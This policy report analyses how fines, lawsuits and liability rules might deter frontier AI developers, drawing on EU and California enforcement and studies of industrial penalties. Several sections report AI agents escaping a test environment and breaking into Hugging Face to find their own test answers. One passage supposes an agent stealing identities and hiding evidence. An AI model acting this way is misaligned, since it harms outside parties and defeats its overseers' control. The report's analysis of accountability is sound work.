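The AI Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office's supervision very cooperative until then. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them a week later. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

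The European Commission's tone hardened after AI agents from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' reporting. In November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

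It is uncertain whether the Commission could fine anyone for these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the companies' testing out of reach. However, the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent that has broken into a stranger's computer is certainly acting in real world conditions, but nobody planned the break-in, and the drafters probably had planned trials in mind.

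If the lawyers are right, the law with the largest fines does not apply to the stage at which these accidents happened. SB 53 does require developers' frameworks to cover risks from using models inside the company, but it caps fines at $1 million.

By late November the EU was still requesting information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, shares that aim. Fines could take years. Under its rules for social media, the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a fine for the incidents of summer 2026 would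 come in 2028. The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In California, the most specific accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Forlini (2026) explains the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

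OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its safety work. That assessment covers some of the risks, since OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical" for hacking. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated. The complaint looks strong on paper because anyone can compare the framework with the reports. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself, but if the Attorney General agreed with the complaint and a court counted one violation per release, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

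In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the harm to children. The inquiry carries no penalty of its own. The agency can generally fine a company for unfair or deceptive acts only if the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, which is how it imposed the $5 billion penalty on Facebook in 2019.

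Regulators have fined AI developers for other reasons. In December 2024 Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other faults that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and had not kept young children off the service. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case took three years from the first investigation and ended with no payment, so a developer estimating how likely it is to pay a fine has to account for the chance that a court will overturn it.

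### The Hugging Face incident and California's suit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to their own test. They gained access to five customer datasets, and the platform found no effect on other customer-facing models or data.

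The attack did little direct damage, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively and tested them with safeguards removed in an environment with exploitable flaws. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it controlled its tests.

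The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. His reply may persuade a judge that the problem is hard, but it also helps Bonta in one respect, because it is difficult to call a danger unforeseeable when every laboratory knows about it.

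Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, may not have required OpenAI to report the hack. Its definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

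The suit asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the violations and obey court orders to change how it works. He alleges that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures" (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users.

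### When a penalty deters

A $2,500 penalty sounds trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and a fine of 3% of turnover sounds large. To judge either, one has to compare it with what the company gains by breaking the rule. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a way to do this. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the penalty it can expect, so a penalty deters if

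p·F > G

where p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping tests that the law requires, and that the extra month is worth $200 million. This is a modest assumption for OpenAI, since $200 million is less than 5% of its monthly revenue (about $4.2 billion, based on annual revenue of about $50 billion). The fine needed to outweigh the gain depends on how likely the developer is to be punished.

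| Chance of having to pay | Fine needed to outweigh a $200 million gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million |
| 50% | $400 million |
| 10% | $2 billion |
| 1% | $20 billion |

A 10% chance of paying a fine is not especially pessimistic, because several things have to happen before a company pays. If regulators have a 50% chance of discovering the breach, a 40% chance of bringing a case once they know, and a 50% chance of winning it and surviving the appeals, the chance that the company pays is 10%. Delay weakens the threat further. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year and expects to pay three years later, a $2 billion fine would have to rise to almost $2.7 billion to have the same effect.

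With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in about ten minutes. The $3 million that New York and Illinois will charge for repeat violations is about half an hour of revenue. Neither penalty would deter the early release even if punishment were certain.

At current revenue, the European cap of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. A fine of that size would outweigh the gain only if the chance of punishment were above 13%. At a 10% chance, the fine would need to be $2 billion. The cap is lower at present because the Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's widely reported revenue for 2025 was roughly $13 billion, which would make the cap $390 million, or less than three days of its current revenue. A fine in 2026 could therefore deter the breach only if the chance of punishment were above 51%.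 If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as in EU competition law, the maximum would rise during a slow case against a fast-growing company.

The same rule threatens Google much more, because the fine is based on turnover that includes its advertising business. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion, or around $10 billion. If Google stood to gain $200 million from releasing a model early, a 2% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset that gain. The maximum is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, so a start-up with sales of €20 million could in principle lose three-quarters of a year's revenue. In California the same start-up would owe no penalty under SB 53, because it earns far less than $500 million. Frontier developers that earn most of their revenue from AI face a weaker European deterrent than an advertising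 company with a similarly capable model.

These calculations assume that the penalty applies to the early release itself, which is true only if the law requires the tests that the developer skipped. SB 53 mostly requires documents. By not assigning a risk tier, a company might save a few people's salaries for a few weeks, say $50,000. A 10% chance of paying $1 million is an expected penalty of $100,000, which is enough to make the company do the work. Penalties of this size can therefore make companies publish reports and answer letters if doing so is cheap and doesn't delay a release. If an honest assessment of loss of control took an extra month, the $200 million would be at stake again, and a fine of $1 million would be far too small.

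A fine too small to deter one breach can still deter others, because some early releases are worth less than $200 million. A company with a comfortable lead may gain only $20 million from releasing a month early. With a 10% chance of being punished, it would wait if the fine were just over $200 million. But a company that expected a lasting lead worth $100 billion from releasing first would see the full 3% fine as a minor expense, even if it were certain to pay it.

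Becker's condition also implies that governments can strengthen a penalty without raising the fine, by making punishment more likely. Increasing the chance of punishment from 10% to 50% raises the expected penalty as much as making the fine five times larger. Illinois's yearly audits may therefore do more than its $3 million cap, and SB 53 makes breaches easier to discover by protecting employees who report them. But neither helps much while the cap is so small. Even if a $3 million fine were certain, the developer would still come out $197 million ahead by releasing the model early.

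The condition assumes that a company weighs money and odds calmly. Executives who dread a public trial may be careful even when the expected penalty is too small to justify it. Others may ignore a fine that should deter them because they are sure they won't be caught.

### What the caps leave out

A company can usually lose more than the headline cap because many penalties apply per violation. The total then depends on how a court counts violations. If a court treated each missing risk tier as a separate violation of SB 53, the three OpenAI releases and four categories in the Midas Project's complaint would make twelve violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million. That is only about two hours of revenue. For the expected penalty to match the $200 million gain, a court would have to find 200 violations if punishment were certain, or 2,000 if the chance of punishment were 10%.

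Daily penalties grow faster, but not fast enough in this example. At $250,000 a day, one violation of the standards in the Schatz–Warner bill would cost $7.5 million over the month. The Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day would come to $30 million, though a court could presumably go higher.

The range is much wider in California's suit against OpenAI. The calculation below assumes $2,500 per violation from both defendants.

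| What the court counts | Number of violations | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who relied on a misleading safety statement (hypothetical) | 1 million | $5 billion |

In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, but the court accepted roughly 240,000 violations because the company had distributed so many misleading brochures and other materials. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore bring a much larger penalty than the claim about the hack. But he would have to show which statements were misleading and how many people they were likely to reach, and judges can set a much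 lower penalty per violation if the total seems unfair.

The suit's demand for profits has no fixed cap, but it deters less than it seems to. If a court takes back exactly what the company gained, the company is no worse off than if it had obeyed the law, and it keeps the gain whenever it escapes punishment. Adding this to Becker's condition gives

p·(F + G) > G

which means that the fine must exceed G·(1 − p)/p. For a $200 million gain and a 10% chance of punishment, the fine must still be more than $1.8 billion, compared with $2 billion if the company could keep its profits. Only certain punishment would make the surrender of profits sufficient by itself.

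The threat would be stronger if a court took all the profit from a model, not just the part that came from releasing it early. If the model earned $3 billion, a 10% chance of losing that would be an expected loss of $300 million, more than the early release was worth. But in this suit, Bonta would have to persuade a court that some identifiable part of OpenAI's income came from the unsafe practices. That would be hard because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of experimental models, not while serving customers, and the company as a whole has been losing money.

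Copyright law has cost one frontier developer far more than any AI safety law has. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated books to build a library for training its models. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful but that keeping the pirated library was not. The settlement covered about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. American copyright law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could have owed from $360 million to $72 billion. Its annualised revenue was around $5 billion at the time, so the settlement equalled nearly four months of sales, whereas the maximum fine under SB 53 equals ten minutes of OpenAI's sales.

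Three features together made that threat credible. The law set a sum for each book without requiring authors to prove their losses, the books were easy to count, and private lawyers could sue for all the owners at once. SB 53 lacks all three. Its penalties do not grow automatically with the number of people a breach endangers, and only one official can enforce them. The settlement is weaker evidence that such sums change conduct, since Anthropic kept its models and continued to grow.

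A lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins it. If sued, OpenAI would have to pay lawyers, search its records and have executives testify. Any evidence that managers had knowingly taken a risk could also drive away business customers.

Court orders may matter most. Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI end the practices and remove the danger they create, and the cost of obeying depends on what the judge requires. Publishing more incident reports would cost OpenAI very little. Isolating every test and monitoring every agent could take a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's existing monitoring already does. OpenAI has already promised some of these measures, so an order would add costs only if it went further than those promises or stopped the company from relaxing the measures later. If an order delayed a single release by a month, it would cost OpenAI $200 million on the assumption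 used above, as much as 200 maximum fines under SB 53.

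## Did financial penalties make other industries safer?

Regulators have fined very few AI developers, so researchers can't yet measure how fines affect them. But American agencies have been fining paper mills and factories for decades and recording what happened afterwards. In the best-measured cases, violations or injuries fell after enforcement, sometimes even at companies that had paid nothing. Most of those companies could fix their faults cheaply, so the results are a better guide to AI rules that are cheap to follow than to expensive ones.

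### Fines on paper mills

Paper mills discharge waste that uses up the oxygen in rivers and fine solids that cloud the water. Each large American mill has a permit that sets a numerical limit on both, and it must report its discharges every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used these reports to follow 217 mills from 1988 to 1996.

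State and federal agencies issued only 24 fines to the mills, which committed 423 violations. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000, or about $2,700 when spread over all the violations. Yet in the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds at mills across the state.

Most of this improvement came from mills that had not been fined. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a fine cut the chance of a violation by 64% at every mill in the state. Including the fined mill's extra response raises the statewide reduction only to 67%, and that extra response was not statistically significant. Managers seem to have taken a fine at another mill as a sign that the regulator might well fine them too.

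The agencies also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine, and these had no detectable effect on violations. An additional inspection reduced violations, but much less than an additional fine did. This is some of the best evidence that financial penalties make a difference, because it compares fines with other measures in the same industry over the same years.

The study has several weaknesses. It includes only 24 fines, imposed by just eight of the 23 authorities. The agencies didn't choose whom to fine at random, and if they tended to act after a bad spell, violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward found that bad spells lasted three months at most, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation, so the end of a bad spell doesn't explain the fall. But a state government that started fining mills may have put pressure on them in other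 ways at the same time.

Mills probably did not respond to fines by lying in their reports, since employees who falsified reports risked prison and the reported violation rates after a fine were similar whether or not an inspector was present. Fines made violations rarer but had no detectable effect on how far the remaining violators exceeded the limit.

### Inspections chosen at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have selected but didn't.

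In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make companies keep better injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit.

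The researchers found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs or drove firms out of business. Their estimate of the effect on sales was imprecise, with a plausible range from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so they could have missed a moderate drop. Levine estimated that one inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost work over five years.

The same three economists later studied another federal programme. According to Arnold Ventures, a charity that funds policy research, it targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The government had again picked some of these workplaces at random, and serious injuries fell by about 9% over five years.

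Random selection determined only which firms were inspected. Inspectors can issue fines, but they also point out hazards and explain the rules, and a manager may fix a broken guard rail simply because someone has noticed it. These studies are therefore strong evidence that inspections prevent injuries, but they don't show how much the fines contribute. They may also understate the effect of enforcement as a whole, because every firm in the comparison group knew that an inspector could come. If that threat had already made all of them safer, the comparison would not detect it.

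### Inspections with and without a penalty

Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of penalties by comparing inspections that led to a penalty with inspections that didn't. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) did this for manufacturers in Pennsylvania, where the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the rules. Injuries fell by 19–24% a year for two years after an inspection with a penalty, with no such fall after an inspection without one. An earlier study, *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979 to 1998*, also found that inspections with penalties worked better, but their estimated effect shrank over time. The table combines the results of the two studies.

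| Period | Injuries after an inspection with a penalty |
|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 19% fewer |
| 1987–91 | 11% fewer |
| 1992–98 | 1% fewer (possibly chance) |
| 1998–2005, Pennsylvania only | 19–24% fewer a year |

The earlier study found the decline in nearly every kind of workplace but could not fully explain it. The same penalty may therefore become much less effective from one decade to the next.

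Comparing inspections in this way has a serious flaw. Inspectors penalise workplaces where they find violations, and a factory that passes its inspection has less to fix, so its injuries would probably fall by less even if penalties had no effect. The mill study is more convincing on this point because the order and the fine were both responses to a violation.

Reviews of this research have mostly been favourable to penalties. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) examined 43 studies. The Institute for Work & Health's summary of the review, *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015), reports strong evidence that inspections with a citation or penalty reduce injuries, while the mere chance of an inspection is less effective. A 2013 review from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical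 evidence, was more sceptical. According to Public Health Law Research, it found a fall in injuries only in the long term and judged the evidence to be of low or very low quality.

The most recent review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), combined twelve studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The results varied so much between studies that this average means little by itself, and nearly all the studies were observational. The two newest studies found a reduction of only 11%, close to the results from randomly selected inspections. Around 10% is probably a safer estimate of an inspection's effect.

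### Publicity about other companies' violations

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about workplaces whose penalties reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory with a $41,000 penalty was much more likely to appear in the local paper than one with a $39,000 penalty, though their violations were probably about equally serious. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure how publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

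*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), a draft of the study, reports 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. There were also fewer accidents serious enough to bring in an inspector. The effect weakened with distance, to about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

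Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. At longer distances, a release does less for each workplace than an inspection would, since earlier research found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same site by 28–48%. But a release reaches every similar workplace in the area at once. The 2017 draft gave a deliberately cautious estimate of at least 40 inspections, so the multiple depends heavily on what one counts. Even the lower figure is impressive, because OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016.

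Johnson measured the effect of publicising a penalty, compared with imposing one quietly. Workplaces on both sides of the cutoff had to pay, and each press release described the violations and the penalty. The study doesn't show that publicity can replace fines, because nobody knows whether press releases about violations would have worked as well if the companies hadn't been fined.

Managers might have reacted because they now expected to be fined themselves, or because they feared what their workers would do. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only where unions were strong, and improved more where local newspapers covered the releases. If managers had simply learned that OSHA was imposing large fines, they should also have reacted where unions were weak. The more likely explanation is that organised workers used the news to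 demand safer conditions. However, areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, and the earlier study of inspections from 1979 to 1998 found larger effects in plants without a union.

Karpoff and his co-authors found that polluters lose little from damage to their reputation because the people they harm do no business with them. OSHA's publicity, by contrast, reached workers, whom the company needed and who were themselves in danger. AI developers also depend heavily on their staff, who can leave for a competitor, but a careless release puts few employees in more danger than the general public.

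### Punishment alone or in combination

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined studies of corporate crime, from price-fixing to pollution, and calculated the average effects of laws, punishments and regulatory policies such as inspections. Punishment alone had no statistically significant effect on managers, companies or whole regions. Several measures used together had a small but statistically significant effect on both managers and companies.

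This doesn't prove that punishment works only in combination, although advocates of mixed enforcement often take it as proof. For companies, the average correlation with lower offending was 0.11 for combined measures and 0.08 for punishment alone, with plausible ranges of 0.01 to 0.22 and −0.02 to 0.18. The first result just passed the usual test of significance and the second just failed it, but the ranges overlap almost completely, so the review doesn't establish that combinations are better. The result for combined measures also comes from only six studies of companies. Even if it is right, a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the differences in how much companies offend.

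The review's finding on punishment seems to contradict the two-thirds reduction at paper mills. Part of the explanation may be that regulators punish the worst offenders most, which can make punishment look useless or even harmful. In Shimshack and Ward's uncorrected figures, mills that had received a formal order were more likely than others to exceed their limits in the following year. After the researchers accounted for each mill's general record, the difference was no longer significant. Many of the studies in the review compare companies at a single point in time and can't make that correction. However, Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs tended to report more deterrence, so the bias doesn't always make punishment look less effective.

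Largely the same team reached a similar result in a follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy deterred companies, and not consistently. The team favours responsive regulation, in which officials start with persuasion and move to harsher measures if a company won't cooperate. 3ie, an organisation that rates research reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the follow-up. Both reviews show the lack of good research more clearly than they show what effect fines have.

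### Data-protection fines on technology companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to several of the companies that develop frontier AI. Since 2018 it has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, a higher cap than the AI Act's 3%. Yet noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of cases before national authorities end in a fine. If that were a company's chance of punishment, a fine would have to be 77 times the gain from a breach to deter it. The chance must be higher for a serious breach by a famous company, because the cases include many minor complaints.

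noyb, a privacy group that files complaints itself, also reports that data-protection professionals consider fines the most effective way to make companies obey. These people see corporate decisions from the inside, but their opinion is not a measurement of conduct. A study like the one on paper mills would be hard to do here, since there are few technology giants and outsiders can't see most of what they do with data. Individual cases are the best available substitute.

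In January 2023 Ireland's data-protection authority fined Meta €390 million, little more than one day of the company's revenue, for personalising advertisements on Facebook and Instagram without a valid legal basis. Meta changed its legal basis but kept personalising the advertisements. It began asking European users for consent only in November, after it had lost in the EU's highest court, Norway had imposed daily fines and European regulators had decided on a wider ban. Users who refused had to pay for a subscription. Enforcement eventually changed Meta's conduct, but the first fine wasn't enough by itself.

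Google complied faster in a simpler case. At the end of 2021, France's privacy regulator fined the company €150 million because users needed more clicks to refuse tracking cookies than to accept them. The fine was based on French cookie rules, not the GDPR. The regulator gave Google three months to fix the problem, with a further penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. In April 2022 Google introduced a button that rejected all cookies. Anyone could check whether the button was there, and adding it took little engineering, though it may have cost Google some advertising income.

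Regulators have also changed companies' conduct without a fine. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* describes how the Irish authority asked Meta in 2024 to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta did so and later made improvements. But the same authority had fined Meta €1.2 billion the year before, so the request still carried a financial threat. Large fines can take years to become final, and TikTok has appealed against one of €530 million.

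### Likelihood, size and duration

Few studies vary the chance of a fine and its size separately, which is necessary to test properly whether the chance matters more. The mill data allow a rough comparison. Shimshack and Ward estimate that fines 1% larger reduce violations by about 0.11%, so doubling every fine would reduce them by about 7%. Imposing one more fine reduced them by more than 60%. This favours frequent fines over large ones, but their equation assumes that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and 24 fines are too few to check that assumption.

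Workplace studies suggest that penalties must also reach a minimum size to improve safety. Schubert and colleagues cite several studies in which high penalties improved safety and low ones didn't. They also describe an American study in which states with more inspections and advisory visits had fewer deaths, but states with higher average penalties did not. A fine probably has to be large enough for managers to notice, but beyond that size, making fines more likely probably improves safety more than making them larger.

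That rule may hold only where compliance is cheap. Shimshack and Ward attribute violations at mills mainly to production levels, maintenance and inattention, which a manager can often correct for less than a fine would cost.

Fines can deter companies that were not fined themselves, but only if the threat is concrete. The possibility of an inspection does little, according to the Institute for Work & Health. An actual fine on a mill in the same state, or a newspaper story about a nearby factory, had a large deterrent effect.

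Estimates of how long the effect lasts range from about a year to at least five years. At the mills, the 64% reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year and could no longer be distinguished from chance. In California, injuries stayed lower for five years after a random inspection. This may be because a new guard rail stays in place, while companies become less careful about permit limits when nobody has been fined recently. By the same reasoning, one penalty might get an AI developer to seal its test environments permanently, but might not keep it testing every new model for an extra month.

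### How far the results apply to AI

The rules most like a mill's permit are those that cost a developer little to follow and that an outsider can check, such as a duty to publish a safety report on the day of release. The mill study suggests that even modest fines would get developers to follow such rules, if regulators actually imposed the fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about twenty times the average mill fine.

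The mill and factory studies don't show how companies behave when compliance costs as much as the $200 million assumed earlier for delaying a valuable model by a month. Meta's response to its first advertising fine is a more relevant but less encouraging precedent.

Unsettled standards make the problem worse because companies learn less from a competitor's fine when the rules are unclear. When a state fines a mill for exceeding its permit, the operators of other mills know which limit to stay below. If a court fined a developer for testing too little, its competitors would learn that courts can punish poor testing, but perhaps not how much testing is enough. They might test much more, or add only the test the court mentioned.

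The small number of developers probably helps a fine on one deter the others. Frontier companies follow each other's legal troubles closely, so news of a fine on OpenAI would reach the boards of Anthropic and Google within hours. The companies' size may weaken this deterrence. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections, though more to other enforcement actions. In Pennsylvania, Haviland and colleagues found no effect in workplaces with more than 250 employees, and frontier developers are far larger than that.

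Companies that operate in several places can also shift their violations from one place to another. Schubert and colleagues describe American companies that committed fewer violations in the state that had caught them and more in other states. An AI developer that sells one model everywhere can't easily make it safer in California alone, but it can postpone a release in Europe or do its riskiest experiments elsewhere.

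The worst harms are rare, so it is hard to learn whether a penalty prevents them. Suppose five developers each had a 2% chance of causing a disaster every year, and fines cut that chance by two-thirds, as they did with violations at the mills. The chance of a decade without a disaster would be 72% with the fines and 36% without them. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the fines had worked, and governments couldn't responsibly wait for clearer results.

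Regulators would have to count smaller failures instead, such as agents escaping from tests or users getting around safeguards. Much of that information comes from developers, just as the mills supplied much of the data on their own pollution. The mills' reports were credible partly because employees who falsified them could go to prison, a much harsher penalty than the fines for pollution.

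## Would making developers pay for the damage they cause work better than fines?

A frontier developer can easily afford a $1 million fine. Damages are harder to ignore because they grow with the harm. Victims can also sue without waiting for a regulator, and nobody has to write a rule for each danger in advance. Damages work best when the harm is small enough for the developer to pay for and clear enough for a victim to trace to the developer. They work much less well for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, and the fixes lawyers have proposed only partly solve that problem.

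### How damages differ from fines

Suppose a developer skips a month of testing, and criminals then use its model to do $3 billion of damage to hospitals. If skipping the tests broke the developer's own safety framework, California's SB 53 would let the state collect at most $1 million for the violation. If the hospitals could prove that the developer's carelessness caused the damage, the developer would owe them $3 billion. But if the model happened to harm nobody, the developer would owe no damages, though it might still owe the fine.

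Victims and their lawyers bring lawsuits for damages themselves. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is deadlocked.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a leading advocate of AI liability, points out in *The case for AI liability* (2025) that experts are nowhere near agreement on how dangerous AI is or how much precaution is worth paying for. Legislators have to agree roughly on both before passing a safety rule, but a court only has to deal with an injury that has already happened. Rules also give companies little reason to do more than the rules require, while a company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

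The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He used "regulation" to mean requirements that apply before anyone suffers harm. Governments usually enforce such requirements with fines. The table shows how his four considerations apply to frontier AI.

| Consideration | Damages do better if | Rules do better if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
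| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than regulators | Regulators understand it better | Favours damages, since developers know their own models best |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what the company owns | Favours rules for the worst disasters |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them and prove it | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace | Varies: a chatbot keeps logs, but a hacker's choice of model may never come to light |
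| Running costs | Harm is rare, so courts seldom have to act | Inspectors can check compliance cheaply | Varies with the rule |

Shavell concluded that most dangerous activities need both liability for harm and safety regulation. Frontier AI is a difficult case because the people who know most about the worst risks work for companies that could not pay for the damage.

### The case for strict liability

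Under current American law, only negligence liability clearly applies to AI developers, and the victim has to prove negligence. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence is too narrow. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough.

Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If OpenAI does all the standard tests on a model and someone then gets round the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, OpenAI will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would have to consider whether releasing the model was worth the risk, and sometimes it should wait until safety techniques improve. Weil doesn't expect this to hold back useful products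 much, because developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm as long as the benefits are larger.

Strict liability traditionally covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can injure people however careful the operator is. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that AI belongs in this category because its creators admit that they don't know what it is capable of. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) made a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that no precaution can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure.

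Weil also helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island. It would make the developer pay if an AI agent's conduct would be a civil wrong for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities and hide the evidence. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped the agent, but the developer would still have to pay under the bill.

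The most ambitious proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, published it on July 24, a few days before Porcaro's article. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
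- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

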